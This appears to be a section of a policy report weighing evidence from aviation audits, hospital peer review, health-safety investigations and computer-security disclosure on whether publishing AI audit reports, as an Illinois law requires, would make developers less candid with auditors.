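ICAO sets international aviation standards, and each member state is responsible for making sure its airlines, airports and mechanics meet them. ICAO's auditors examine whether the state has the laws, inspectors and procedures to do this. The state first fills in a questionnaire and checklists, then the auditors visit to check its answers, and afterwards the state submits a plan to fix any problems. Like an AI developer, the state supplies much of the evidence and could lose money if the results look bad.

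ICAO opened up the results gradually.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Compulsory audits replace voluntary, confidential assessments |
| 2002 | Other governments can read summaries on a restricted website |
| 2004 | Member states decide that other governments should see the full reports |
| March 2006 | National aviation chiefs agree to publish results within two years |
| July 2008 | Every audited state has consented to some publication |

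The hardest step was letting the public see the results. FlightGlobal (2006) reported that at the 2006 conference in Montreal, six African states, Panama and Cuba argued that only governments should see them, because publication could hurt their airlines or tourism. Seychelles' conference paper, *Transparency and Sharing of Safety Information* (2006), warned that other countries might use the results for blacklists and that findings could be out of date by the time people read them. It also questioned whether the results were reliable, because the audits concentrated on documented systems and some African states with poor safety records had scored well above leading regulators.

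Seychelles wanted to wait for another round of audits and to publish each state's repair plan alongside the findings. It did not argue that publication would make governments less candid with auditors. That could mean few governments expected that effect, but a government could hardly threaten to withhold safety information without appearing to hide something.

Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's Council, offered the objectors two years to improve before publication. Within half an hour, states that had just spoken against the plan were supporting it, and many asked for help paying for improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission then said they would support only states that agreed to disclosure. By the end of the conference, about 70 states had authorised publication, according to ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006). William Voss,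 who ran ICAO's air navigation bureau, thought the deadline would worry governments into improving their oversight. He also thought secrecy was unfair to countries such as Tanzania and Cape Verde, because it hid the large improvements they had made for little money.

All the audited states had consented to publication by July 2008, although six, including Iran and Zimbabwe, had missed the March deadline. The terms were fairly mild, since each state could choose whether to publish its full report or a one-page chart of how far it had implemented the main elements of safety oversight. Other governments could still read the full report in confidence. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) considered it an open question how well this served transparency and accountability. In Illinois, the public will get more than a chart, but officials will get less than the full reports that ICAO gives governments.

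States did not respond by shutting the auditors out. At the time of the 2006 conference, ICAO had not yet audited seven member states, and another seven had not submitted a repair plan after their first audit. By July 2008, ICAO had audited three of the seven unaudited states, and Micronesia was the only one of the seven without a repair plan still listed as lacking one. Three of the four states still unaudited were Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia, where war is a more likely explanation than publicity.

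Publication may not have caused this. ICAO had adopted a procedure in 2005 for reporting persistently uncooperative states to all other members, and it was also giving states more help. More importantly, these figures show whether states let auditors in and answered their findings, but an official can do both without mentioning a problem the auditors missed.

The weakness that Seychelles described makes a loss of candour especially hard to detect. If auditors mostly check documents, a government that wants a better published score can write better procedures without doing better inspections. Researchers could look for this by comparing each state's ICAO scores with the results of other countries' inspections of its aircraft. If the scores improved after 2008 but the inspection results did not, governments had probably improved their paperwork without improving their oversight.

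## Peer-review privilege and inspection reports in hospitals

Pilots who report a mistake mostly worry about their regulator or their airline. American doctors also worry that a patient will sue them, so US law protects much of what they say when reviewing each other's work, mainly through privilege. Hospitals are therefore a good place to look for evidence on whether people speak more freely when outsiders can't obtain what they said. Hospitals have also had a dispute, much like the one over AI audits, about whether private inspectors should publish their reports.

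### How the law protects peer review

In clinical peer review, doctors assess the qualifications and work of other doctors, usually colleagues at the same hospital. A committee might check a surgeon's record before letting them operate there, or meet after a death to work out what went wrong. It can recommend more training or restrict what the doctor may do in the hospital. Hospitals need a peer review system to be accredited and to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

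A federal court in Washington gave an influential defence of keeping these meetings secret in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc* (1970). The plaintiff in a malpractice suit over Frank Bredice's death in 1966 had asked the hospital for the minutes of any committee that discussed it. The judge refused to order their release, reasoning that doctors can't criticise each other constructively if they fear that a suggestion will become "a denunciation of a colleague's conduct" in court. The ruling created a qualified privilege, which a plaintiff could overcome only in extraordinary circumstances. The privilege covered reviews of past treatment but not the treatment records.

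The judge heard testimony from one doctor but cited no data on how doctors behave without a privilege. The judge predicted that disclosure would end the discussions. This prediction was probably too strong, because hospitals needed the meetings for accreditation. The more likely danger was that doctors would keep meeting but say less.

Most legislatures accepted the court's reasoning. Benson, Benson and Stein (2016), in *Hospital Quality Improvement*, found that the District of Columbia and every state except New Jersey had some form of peer review privilege. All but ten states also protected the confidentiality of peer review outside court. A 1986 federal law gives reviewers limited immunity from damages if a doctor they discipline sues them, but it doesn't make their records privileged.

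The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 set up a voluntary system of patient safety organisations, which collect reports of errors and near misses from many hospitals, look for common causes and recommend fixes. The Act also gives these reports a federal privilege, so with few exceptions nobody can demand them or use them in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings. The privilege doesn't cover patients' medical records or the facts of what happened.

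Suppose a surgeon cuts the wrong duct, and an anaesthetist tells the review committee that the surgeon made the same mistake twice last year. In most states, the patient's lawyer can get the medical records and question the anaesthetist under oath about the operation, but can't read the committee's minutes. The lawyer may therefore never know to ask about the two earlier cases.

### The case for secrecy and what it costs

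The American Hospital Association (2017) argues in a brief to the US Supreme Court, written with another hospital group, that most medical errors come from faulty systems, and that hospitals can fix those systems only if staff describe what went wrong. For example, anaesthetists learned that colleagues sometimes connected oxygen tubing to nitrous oxide tubing, and the solution was to redesign the equipment so the two wouldn't fit together. The association warns that without a dependable privilege, some hospitals won't join patient safety organisations, and some doctors will leave out their errors or describe them too vaguely to be useful.

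The brief also reports that hospitals in a voluntary programme for reporting infections had a 32 percent drop in infections compared with hospitals outside it. This suggests that collecting safety data helps, but it doesn't show that hospitals would have withheld the data without a privilege.

This secrecy makes it harder for injured patients to learn what happened to them. Claudia Mejia contracted flesh-eating bacteria in a Florida hospital after giving birth, and twelve days later lost both legs and most of her arms. She sued to find out what had happened. *Peer Review Is Threatened, but (P)So What* (Arnold, 2013) describes how her case came to symbolize a long fight over whether patients could see hospitals' records of such incidents.

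The hospital association replies that plaintiffs can still get their own medical records, hire experts and question staff. But a patient who doesn't know what the hospital discovered doesn't know what to ask for, and an auditor who depends on volunteered information has the same problem. Records of similar incidents involving other patients may be even harder to find through questioning.

Secrecy can also hide a review that is dishonest or never takes place. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, describes a study of Redding Medical Center in California, where two heart doctors performed unnecessary procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002. One of them brought in so much money that he could block peer review, and California's peer review privilege did not make the hospital willing to investigate.

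Benson and colleagues argue that legislators should abolish all special protections for peer review. They think secrecy lets committees be too lenient with friends and too harsh with rivals, because the reviewers usually work alongside the doctor under review. In an Oregon case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, a surgeon turned down a partnership at a local clinic and set up a competing practice. Doctors linked to the clinic then used the hospital's peer review process against him. AI auditors are more likely to be too lenient than too harsh.

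### Comparing states with different protections

If privilege makes doctors more candid, states with a stronger privilege should have more effective peer review. Scheutzow (1999), in *State Medical Peer Review*, tested a version of this prediction. When a hospital restricts a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, it must report this to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that other hospitals consult before hiring. Scheutzow sorted the states and the District of Columbia into four groups by the strength of their privilege, classified their rules on immunity, confidentiality and reporting, and compared these laws with the 3,328 disciplinary actions that hospitals reported over five years in the 1990s.

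Neither a stronger privilege nor immunity led to more reports. The only laws that increased reporting were those with heavy penalties for failing to report disciplinary actions to state authorities. According to Public Citizen, hospitals in states with heavy penalties were 40 percent more likely to have reported at least one action than hospitals in states with no penalty, after adjusting for differences between hospitals. For typical mid-sized urban hospitals, the increase came to 11 extra reports per 100 hospitals over five years.

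These results are some evidence against privilege, but the study measured candour only indirectly, by how often hospitals disciplined doctors and reported it. Doctors could speak frankly in a committee that then recommends training instead of suspension, and the database would have no record of it. Scheutzow acknowledged that the best peer review might catch problems early enough to make discipline unnecessary, but assumed that more peer review would produce more reports because the existing level was so low.

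University of Washington researchers looked at 4,743 hospitals and found that only about a third reported any disciplinary action against a doctor between 1991 and 1995. For comparison, the Harvard Medical Practice Study estimated that negligent care injured 27,179 hospital patients in New York in a single year. Not every negligent injury calls for a suspension, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most hospitals either failed to discipline many doctors who needed it or did not report the discipline.

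The study also had little power to show what happens with no privilege at all, because Scheutzow classified only three states (New Jersey, Oklahoma and West Virginia) as having none. New Jersey and West Virginia were also two of the three states with the heaviest penalties, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having no privilege from the effect of heavy penalties. The third heavy-penalty state was California, which has far more hospitals than the other two, so the result for penalties may mostly reflect how California differs from the rest of the country.

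The finding about penalties still makes sense, because a hospital knows when it has suspended a doctor, and a state can punish it for not reporting the suspension. It would be much harder to punish a doctor for failing to mention a doubt about a colleague. In one survey that Public Citizen cites, 96 percent of doctors agreed that they should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45 percent of those who had encountered such a colleague had not reported them.

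Hospitals also found ways to keep a case out of the database. In a 1994 study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, 20 percent said that since the database opened, they had more often used measures they didn't have to report. Some required training instead of restricting a doctor's work, some let doctors resign, and 5 percent more often used suspensions shorter than 31 days. The database isn't open to the public, but the prospect of other hospitals reading a report was apparently enough to change how these hospitals disciplined doctors.

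An AI developer might try to stay below the Illinois threshold for material deviations by describing one serious lapse as several small ones. That could weaken the published report even if staff answer every question honestly.

Later writers have continued to rely on Scheutzow's results. Benson and colleagues cited them 17 years later as the evidence that only penalties affect reporting. The data are now about 30 years old and predate the federal privilege for patient safety reports.

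### Florida opens its records

In November 2004, Florida voters approved Amendment 7, a state constitutional amendment that gave patients access to hospitals' records of mistakes. The amendment, called the Patients' Right to Know About Adverse Medical Incidents, won 81.2 percent of the vote, according to Dunberg's *Just What the Doctor Ordered* (2012). Trial lawyers had promoted it after doctors campaigned to limit malpractice payouts.

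The amendment, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 938* (2005), gives patients a right to see "any records made or received in the course of business" about any adverse medical incident. The right covers incidents that could have hurt someone but didn't, and incidents involving other patients, whose names stay hidden. Legislators narrowed the amendment in 2005, but in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court read it broadly and struck down some of the state's protections for peer review.

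Florida therefore removed a protection that other states kept, which should have made it a good test of the candour argument. Barach (2005), in *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation*, thought the harm was already obvious a year later. Barach, then an associate dean for patient safety at the University of Miami, wrote that staff had begun to report fewer incidents. Some hospitals had apparently stopped holding conferences about deaths and complications, or had sanitised them, and many presenters used fictitious data. Many organisations were telling doctors and nurses not to discuss an incident without a lawyer present.

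This is the most direct evidence from Florida, because it describes what people stopped saying. But Barach, a strong critic of the amendment, gave no counts and called the evidence about conferences anecdotal. Another amendment, passed the same day, required the state to revoke the licence of any doctor with three malpractice findings, which would have given doctors a good reason to keep quiet even if hospital records had stayed secret.

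Arnold looked for less direct evidence of the same fear. Florida hospitals had lost much of their state protection, but they could try to regain it by sending their reviews to a patient safety organisation, since federal law made those reports privileged. If hospitals badly wanted secrecy, Florida should have had unusually many of these organisations. Arnold examined registrations when there were 78 organisations across 31 states and found that Florida did not use them much more than other states did.

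One possible explanation is that hospitals could manage without the privilege. Arnold concluded instead that patient safety organisations were not attractive enough even to hospitals with a special reason to use them. Hospitals may also have doubted that state courts would respect the federal privilege. The hospital association's brief says that such doubts had discouraged some hospitals from joining, although it also describes Florida hospitals as leaders in joining these organisations. Registrations can't show which explanation is right, because they count organisations, not the hospitals that join them or what doctors report. They are an even less direct measure of candour than Scheutzow's disciplinary reports.

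The doubts about state courts were justified. *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc*, as summarized by Justia, concerned whether the federal Act overrode Amendment 7. The Florida Supreme Court decided in January 2017 that it did not, so patients could obtain incident reports that the hospital considered protected. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

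In October 2017 the Florida court extended patients' right of access to include reports by outside reviewers whom a hospital had hired to examine an incident (*Hospitals Must Give Florida Patients External Peer Review Reports*, 2017). Of the Florida cases, this one is closest to an AI audit, because the hospital chose an outside expert and then had to disclose the conclusions. Patients still have to request the reports, whereas Illinois requires publication.

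Comparing what hospital staff reported internally in Florida and in neighbouring states, before and after 2004, would tell us much more than registrations do. We might expect the hospital association to have presented such figures if it had them, but its 2017 brief relied on predictions that reporting "may" fall, almost 13 years after Florida voters approved the amendment. Dunberg, who also opposed the amendment, wrote in 2012 that it was too early to know its effect on peer review. The collapse in candour that the *Bredice* court predicted would have been harder to miss than a moderate loss, which could easily have gone unmeasured.

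### The proposal to publish inspection reports

Amendment 7 helps people who already suspect that something went wrong. Many hospitals hire a private accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, and Medicare accepts its approval in place of a government inspection. In April 2017 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed that accreditors publish what they found, a policy closer to the Illinois rule than to Amendment 7.

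AAPC's *Survey results that are now private may soon go public* quotes the details of the rule, which would have required accreditors to post their final inspection reports within 90 days of giving the information to the facility. The reports would have included each statement of a deficiency, along with the facility's accepted plan for correcting it. Accreditors would have had to publish the most recent three years of reports. The rule covered both routine inspections and those prompted by complaints, and applied well beyond hospitals. About 40 percent of hospices had this kind of inspection in 2015.

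Some inspection reports were already public, but others were not. Healthcare Dive reported that CMS hoped to end this inconsistency and to tell consumers about problems such as medication errors, patient abuse and operations on the wrong part of the body. Consumer advocates and business groups supported the plan, while accreditors and hospitals opposed it, according to ProPublica's *Accreditors Can Keep Their Hospital Inspection Reports Secret, Feds Decide*. The Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ), which runs a website of hospital inspection reports, also submitted a statement of support, according to its article *CMS withdraws proposal that would have increased access to hospital inspection reports*.

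The Joint Commission's president, Mark Chassin, told CMS that the proposal would seriously damage efforts to improve health care. According to Dark Daily, one of the Commission's concerns was that hospitals might be less open about where they could improve. This is almost exactly the worry about AI audits. The Commission was in a good position to know how hospitals talk to inspectors, but it also had a commercial interest in keeping its clients happy.

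It also warned that accreditors could struggle to create new standards. Dark Daily doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that hospitals would object more to a tough standard if the public could see them fail it. AI developers might promise less in their safety frameworks for the same reason.

CMS withdrew the proposal in August 2017. According to the final rule, quoted in Healthcare Facilities Today's *CMS drops proposal to make survey reports public* (2017), the Social Security Act prohibits CMS from disclosing accreditors' reports or forcing accreditors to disclose them. CMS was concerned that its plan might look like an attempt to get around that ban. Binder's *A Disappointing Setback For Health Care Transparency* (2017) blamed lobbying by special interests instead. Binder runs the Leapfrog Group, which campaigns for hospitals to disclose more about their quality.

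Lobbying may have mattered, but CMS did not say that publication would make hospitals less candid. Becker's ASC Review's *CMS withdraws proposal that would have made accreditation reports public* quotes the agency as saying that it was still committed to letting patients review inspection findings and that the proposal needed more work. Since the obstacle is in a statute, Congress would probably have to change the law before CMS could adopt a similar rule.

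The withdrawal also deprived researchers of an unusually good experiment. Reports on facilities with private accreditors would have gone from confidential to public, and facilities whose reports were already public would have served as a comparison group. If inspectors had then found fewer problems only in the first group, and patients' health had not improved to match, that would have been fairly good evidence that either hospitals had become more guarded or inspectors more lenient, though it wouldn't have shown which.

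### England's safe space

England publishes the conclusions of some safety investigations but protects what witnesses tell the investigators. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023, investigates serious safety problems in the National Health Service (NHS) and elsewhere in English health care. The law calls its protection for evidence a "safe space". The government's *HSSIB safe space fact sheet* compares this protection to the rules for investigating air and marine accidents, and argues that inquiries had shown NHS staff needed more confidence to give information.

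HSSIB's investigators can enter premises and demand documents, so they don't depend entirely on goodwill. In return, the law prohibits them from disclosing what they gather, with limited exceptions. Anyone seeking disclosure can apply to the High Court. HSSIB's *Sharing information* explains that the court must consider whether disclosure would deter people from helping future investigations or hinder safety improvements. The *Bredice* court considered similar interests, but in England they are written into the law.

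The published reports have restrictions too. According to the MDU Journal's *Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch*, nobody can use HSSIB's findings as evidence in legal proceedings. HSSIB's *Tackling health inequity* adds that the reports don't name individuals or organisations and can't assign blame or liability. Investigators also check that the organisations involved have met their separate legal duty to be open with patients they have harmed. This should make secrecy less harmful to patients, who can learn what happened to them from the hospital even if they never see the witness statements.

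The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of UK health professions, criticised the plan for "secret 'safe space' investigations" and said that it should not come at the expense of professional accountability. If a nurse tells an investigator that a surgeon is dangerous, someone needs to act quickly to protect other patients. HSSIB says it can alert national organisations to a serious or continuing risk, so some information can leave the safe space, but each exception gives a cautious witness another reason to say less.

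The government did not think every investigation needed this protection. An official told the UK Parliament's *Joint Committee on the Draft Health Service Safety Investigations Bill* that a programme of about 1,000 maternity investigations would stay outside the safe space, because each was meant to be the only investigation of its case. About 30 broader national investigations would be inside it. Researchers could compare how much information staff volunteered in the two programmes, though parents and staff may approach the investigation of a baby's death very differently from a study of a national problem.

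It is not yet clear whether the safe space has made staff more open. The government's *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment* lists greater public confidence and a stronger culture of learning among its intended effects rather than as observed results. An anonymous survey of witnesses after each investigation could ask whether they had held anything back and whether they had known about the legal protection.

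Illinois could adopt parts of the English system and still require developers to publish audit reports. A law could keep an auditor's interview notes out of lawsuits. It could also bar plaintiffs from using the published report as evidence, which would remove some of the legal risk of talking to the auditor. Lawyers could still read the report and look for other evidence of the same problem, as they can in England. But we can't tell from England's experience how candid organisations would be if the published report named them, as an Illinois report will.

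Patient Safety Learning describes a Health Bill that would move HSSIB's investigations into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care providers in England. The safe space would remain, and the Commission could not share protected material outside its investigation team. But NHS staff may still be reluctant to tell a regulator about their mistakes, just as US pilots were reluctant to report theirs to the agency that could punish them.

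## Vulnerability disclosure and breach reports in computer security

A nurse or an engineer can often keep a mistake from an investigator, but a software company can't hide a flaw from the outside researcher who found it. Publication then serves mainly as a deadline for fixing the flaw, and it seems to work fairly well. After a break-in, by contrast, the company hires an investigator who depends on it for access. Fear of lawsuits has led lawyers to keep much of what these investigators learn out of writing.

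### How disclosure deadlines work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, for example to read someone's private files. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds one tells the vendor privately and holds back the details while the vendor works on a fix. Some finders let the vendor decide when to publish, while others set a deadline, usually 90 days.

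Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, did much to make 90-day disclosure deadlines the norm. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that for over a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the timing, but many fixes took more than six months and vendors never fixed some flaws. The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws on their own, so a slow fix could leave users exposed even if nobody had published the flaw.

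Under the current policy, Project Zero sends the vendor a detailed technical description, and the vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. Otherwise Project Zero publishes on day 90. The vendor can get a 14-day extension if it commits to releasing a fix in that time, but the details still come out by day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

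Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the vendor, the affected product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw. Willis (2025) announced this practice as a trial, intended to alert companies that build the flawed component into their own products, because fixes often take a long time to reach users through those companies. The announcements leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. An AI auditor could similarly announce at once that it had found a material deviation and describe it later.

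A vendor can't keep a flaw secret by fixing it, whereas an audit firm can keep one secret by satisfying its regulator within 12 months. If a vendor releases a fix on day 20, the details are published on day 50, earlier than if it had done nothing. The vendor still has good reason to hurry, because publication does much less damage once users have the fix.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from SecurityFocus, a website about security flaws, and CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. The study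 later became a journal article, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

The result depends on how the researchers allowed for differences between flaws. Shape of Code (2016), a blog post that replots their data from 2001 to 2003, presents the raw curves as conflicting with the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. But raw curves could easily mislead. If people tend to report the most serious flaws privately, vendors will patch those flaws quickly because they are serious, and private reporting will look more effective than it is.

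Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts and sent vendors a useful analysis. Good private communication may therefore add to the effect of publicity, which is mildly encouraging for auditors who have to talk to a company and then publish their findings.

In newer figures from Google itself, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws with a 90-day deadline between February 2015, when the 14-day extension began, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3 percent, without a fix. About an eighth of the fixes arrived during the extension, so many vendors seem to work to the deadline. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response became 40 percent faster over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency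 of its security updates.

These figures have no comparison group, and vendors may have had other reasons to speed up. They may also have gained some of that speed by putting off other work. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of reports from researchers who set no deadline. An AI developer might likewise rush to fix whatever its auditor is about to publish and leave unfixed a more dangerous problem that the auditor hasn't found.

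Publishing an unfixed flaw could also help attackers. Project Zero argues that the effect is small, because it usually publishes only one of several flaws that an attacker would need, and because turning that flaw into a working attack takes skill and time. AI has probably weakened that argument. In November 2026, 35 business groups told Congress that advanced AI systems can now find and exploit flaws "at machine speed" (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

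Google has made exceptions to its deadlines in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that stayed private for 216 days. Some dangerous behaviour in AI models may be just as hard to fix, so a strict deadline for publishing it would need either exceptions or security redactions like those Illinois allows.

### When the finder already knows

Disclosure deadlines provide good evidence that publicity gets known problems fixed, but little evidence about candour. In the small model from earlier, Project Zero is like an auditor who is certain to find the problem without help. The company would gain nothing by hiding it, so telling the auditor is worthwhile even without an extra penalty.

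Vendors still know some things the finder doesn't, such as whether they ignored an earlier warning about the same flaw, but the finder can check much of what matters. For example, Project Zero has caught several patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. If a vendor says a report is invalid or that it won't issue a fix, Project Zero publishes the details, so a vendor that wrongly plays down a flaw loses its 90 days of secrecy. Project Zero says vendors now assess its reports much more carefully.

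An AI auditor can use the same kind of pressure for problems that are visible from outside, such as when it gets a released model to give dangerous help with a weapon. But testing the model wouldn't show the auditor that a team reran an evaluation because the first score was too high.

### The Capital One report

After a break-in, a company usually hires a forensic firm to work out how the attackers got in and what they took. Like an auditor, the forensic firm needs access to the company's systems and staff. To keep the findings from anyone who sues, companies in the US often call a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires and directs the forensic firm. US law protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, sometimes including those with a lawyer's consultants, and it separately protects documents prepared because of expected litigation.

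In 2019, Capital One, a US bank, had lawyers direct its investigation after someone stole personal data belonging to about 100 million of its customers. According to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after it discovered the theft. The bank and the law firm together hired Mandiant, a forensic firm, to investigate. Mandiant wrote a thorough report on which defences had failed and what the bank should change. The report went first to the lawyers, then to the bank's legal department and board. According to Willkie (2020), about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm also received it.

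Customers suing Capital One asked for Mandiant's report on the theft. On 26 May 2020 a magistrate judge ruled that the report was not protected from disclosure, because the bank would have had it prepared even without the prospect of a lawsuit, as Sidley's *In Re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* explains. The district court upheld the order a month later, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. The court gave weight to the bank's contract with Mandiant, which predated the theft, and to the fact that technical staff and managers had read the report. The bank had reclassified Mandiant's fees as legal expenses, but the report still wasn't protected.

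The ruling made it riskier for companies to use a report to improve security, because the more people use it that way, the more it looks like an ordinary business document that a court can order the company to hand over. But the report went to the customers' lawyers, not to the public, so the reaction to the ruling is evidence about fear of lawsuits more than fear of publicity.

### Findings that nobody writes down

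Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. The researchers took notes instead of recording, because early conversations suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or unwilling to take part. They later sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

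All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage the forensic firm to write a final report, and about half normally told it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. One lawyer got a written report about three-quarters of the time before the Capital One ruling, but no more than about a quarter of the time since.

Lawyers who did want a report paid close attention to its wording. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations, because if a client follows only three out of nine and then suffers another breach, a plaintiff can point to the six it didn't follow.

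Companies with the worst security were the least likely to get a written report. Several lawyers would ask for one if the attackers had beaten strong defences, but not if the investigation had revealed terrible security or a lawsuit looked likely. Anyone who studied only the written reports would therefore overestimate how good companies' security was.

Many of the lawyers thought oral advice was enough, but most investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody is going to read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person who hears the advice may soon leave the company. Without a written report, IT staff also have no document to show managers when asking for money.

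The interviews can't show how common these practices are. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and lawyers who specialise in breaches have a commercial reason to stress the legal danger, since it keeps them in charge of the response. But many of the people who described these practices followed them themselves, which makes their account fairly convincing.

### Silence toward the investigator and silence in the record

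Schwarcz and colleagues mainly found evidence that breached companies share information with investigators but make sure nobody writes it down, rather than hiding it from investigators. That makes sense, because a company with attackers in its network needs help and has an urgent reason to say what it knows. A developer going through a routine AI audit has no such emergency, so its staff could be less open with the auditor than breached companies are with investigators.

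Efforts to control the record can also limit what investigators learn. Some lawyers insisted on being included in every email. Some had the employees who knew the network best leave calls as soon as they had answered a question. Many lawyers preferred a forensic firm that had never worked for the client, because a court would be less likely to treat its work as ordinary business. Investigators said such rules slowed them down, and one warned that evidence can disappear while they wait for a lawyer to pass on a request.

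Leaving findings out of the written record also makes later investigations harder. Even an auditor who can demand every document can't get one that doesn't exist, so facts the company could have been forced to hand over come out only if an employee volunteers them. If an AI developer's lawyers told staff to discuss bad test results only by phone, an Illinois auditor could read everything on file and never learn about the first score.

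Outsiders who asked about breaches usually got little in writing. An insurance broker said that lawyers would show insurers slides but not let them take photos. Lawyers were more likely to refuse external auditors than other outsiders, and sometimes argued against having a report at all because someone might request it. One insurer tried asking what went wrong only after it had paid the claim, so that an honest answer couldn't cost the client its payout. Clients and their lawyers often held back anyway, perhaps because the answer could still hurt them in court.

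People with power over a company were better able to get information about a breach. A state insurance regulator could usually get it from insurers because it could threaten their licences. Companies that take card payments have to let a certified investigator examine any breach involving card data and share the results with the card industry's standards body, so their lawyers can't simply decide that there will be no report.

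Illinois has similar power over AI developers, since the auditor has to write and sign a report every year. That should prevent the most extreme case, in which nothing is written down. The lawyers would then have to focus on the auditor's wording and on what the company's staff write during the rest of the year. I worry less about the staff's records than about the auditor's wording, but only where the safety framework requires staff to keep those records.

 

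### Security audits before a breach

Companies also hire outsiders to check their defences before anything goes wrong. These checks are more like AI audits than breach investigations are. Courts rarely protect the resulting reports from plaintiffs. If fear of disclosure generally stopped companies from looking for problems, we would expect them to avoid these checks.

Most participants in the study thought that this danger was more theoretical than real, and that the benefit of better security easily outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would one day get hold of the report. A few lawyers disagreed, and one said that the lack of privilege discouraged clients from having their security tested and made frank assessments less likely. Schwarcz and colleagues found little evidence that these worries had much effect on what companies did before a breach.

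These worries affected the reports. Several lawyers tried to prevent assessments that made a client look bad, partly because they thought security firms exaggerated problems to sell more services. One lawyer described a report covered in red warnings as a plaintiff's dream, and told the people who wrote another terrible report to leave it as a draft. Another lawyer removed dramatic language and unrealistic deadlines before the client saw the report. An AI developer in Illinois couldn't leave its audit report in draft forever, but it could ask for the same kinds of edits.

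This is only modest reassurance about published AI audits, because a company can reasonably hope that a security assessment will stay private. A plaintiff normally gets one only after a breach, a lawsuit and a demand for the document. An Illinois developer, by contrast, knows from the start that its report will be on its website.

### Different reports for customers and the public

Cloud and software companies already issue security audit reports at two levels of detail. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The more thorough kind of SOC 2 report, Type 2, describes the auditor's tests and their results, including any controls that failed. Companies usually share it with customers under a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report is a short version that anyone may read,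 and it includes the auditor's opinion but not the tests or their results.

For example, an auditor might find that a company took three weeks to close the accounts of two employees who had left. A customer with the SOC 2 report can read about this and ask what the company has changed. Someone who downloads the SOC 3 report will probably learn only that the auditor was satisfied overall.

This lets the customers with the most at stake see the details without giving attackers or journalists a list of failures. An AI developer could likewise give large customers a fuller report than it publishes. But many people a dangerous model could hurt are not customers and would have to rely on the public version.

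It is hard to tell whether restricting access to SOC 2 reports makes companies more candid with their auditors. Companies generally choose to have these audits, often because customers ask for them, and no comparable group has to publish the full results.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies that share technical information about attacks and defences with the government or each other. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists an exemption from freedom of information requests, limits on liability for sharing, and a guarantee that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege. The Act also protects against some regulatory uses of the information, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

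The Act is more useful for warning others about an attacker than for admitting a mistake. A bank can share the address of a server that is attacking it without mentioning that it ignored advice to fix the weakness the attacker used. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that the Act covers only certain kinds of information and certain government offices, and that plaintiffs may still be able to use the same information in a lawsuit that isn't about the sharing. The Act also does nothing to make companies investigate a breach properly or record what they find.

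One proposal is a broader privilege for everything a company produces while responding to a breach, which would still apply if the company shared the material with insurers, regulators or auditors. In return, companies would have to disclose standardised facts about the breach that regulators and plaintiffs could use. An AI audit law could make a similar trade by protecting an auditor's interview notes while requiring the developer to publish basic facts, such as which tests it ran and when, and every score.

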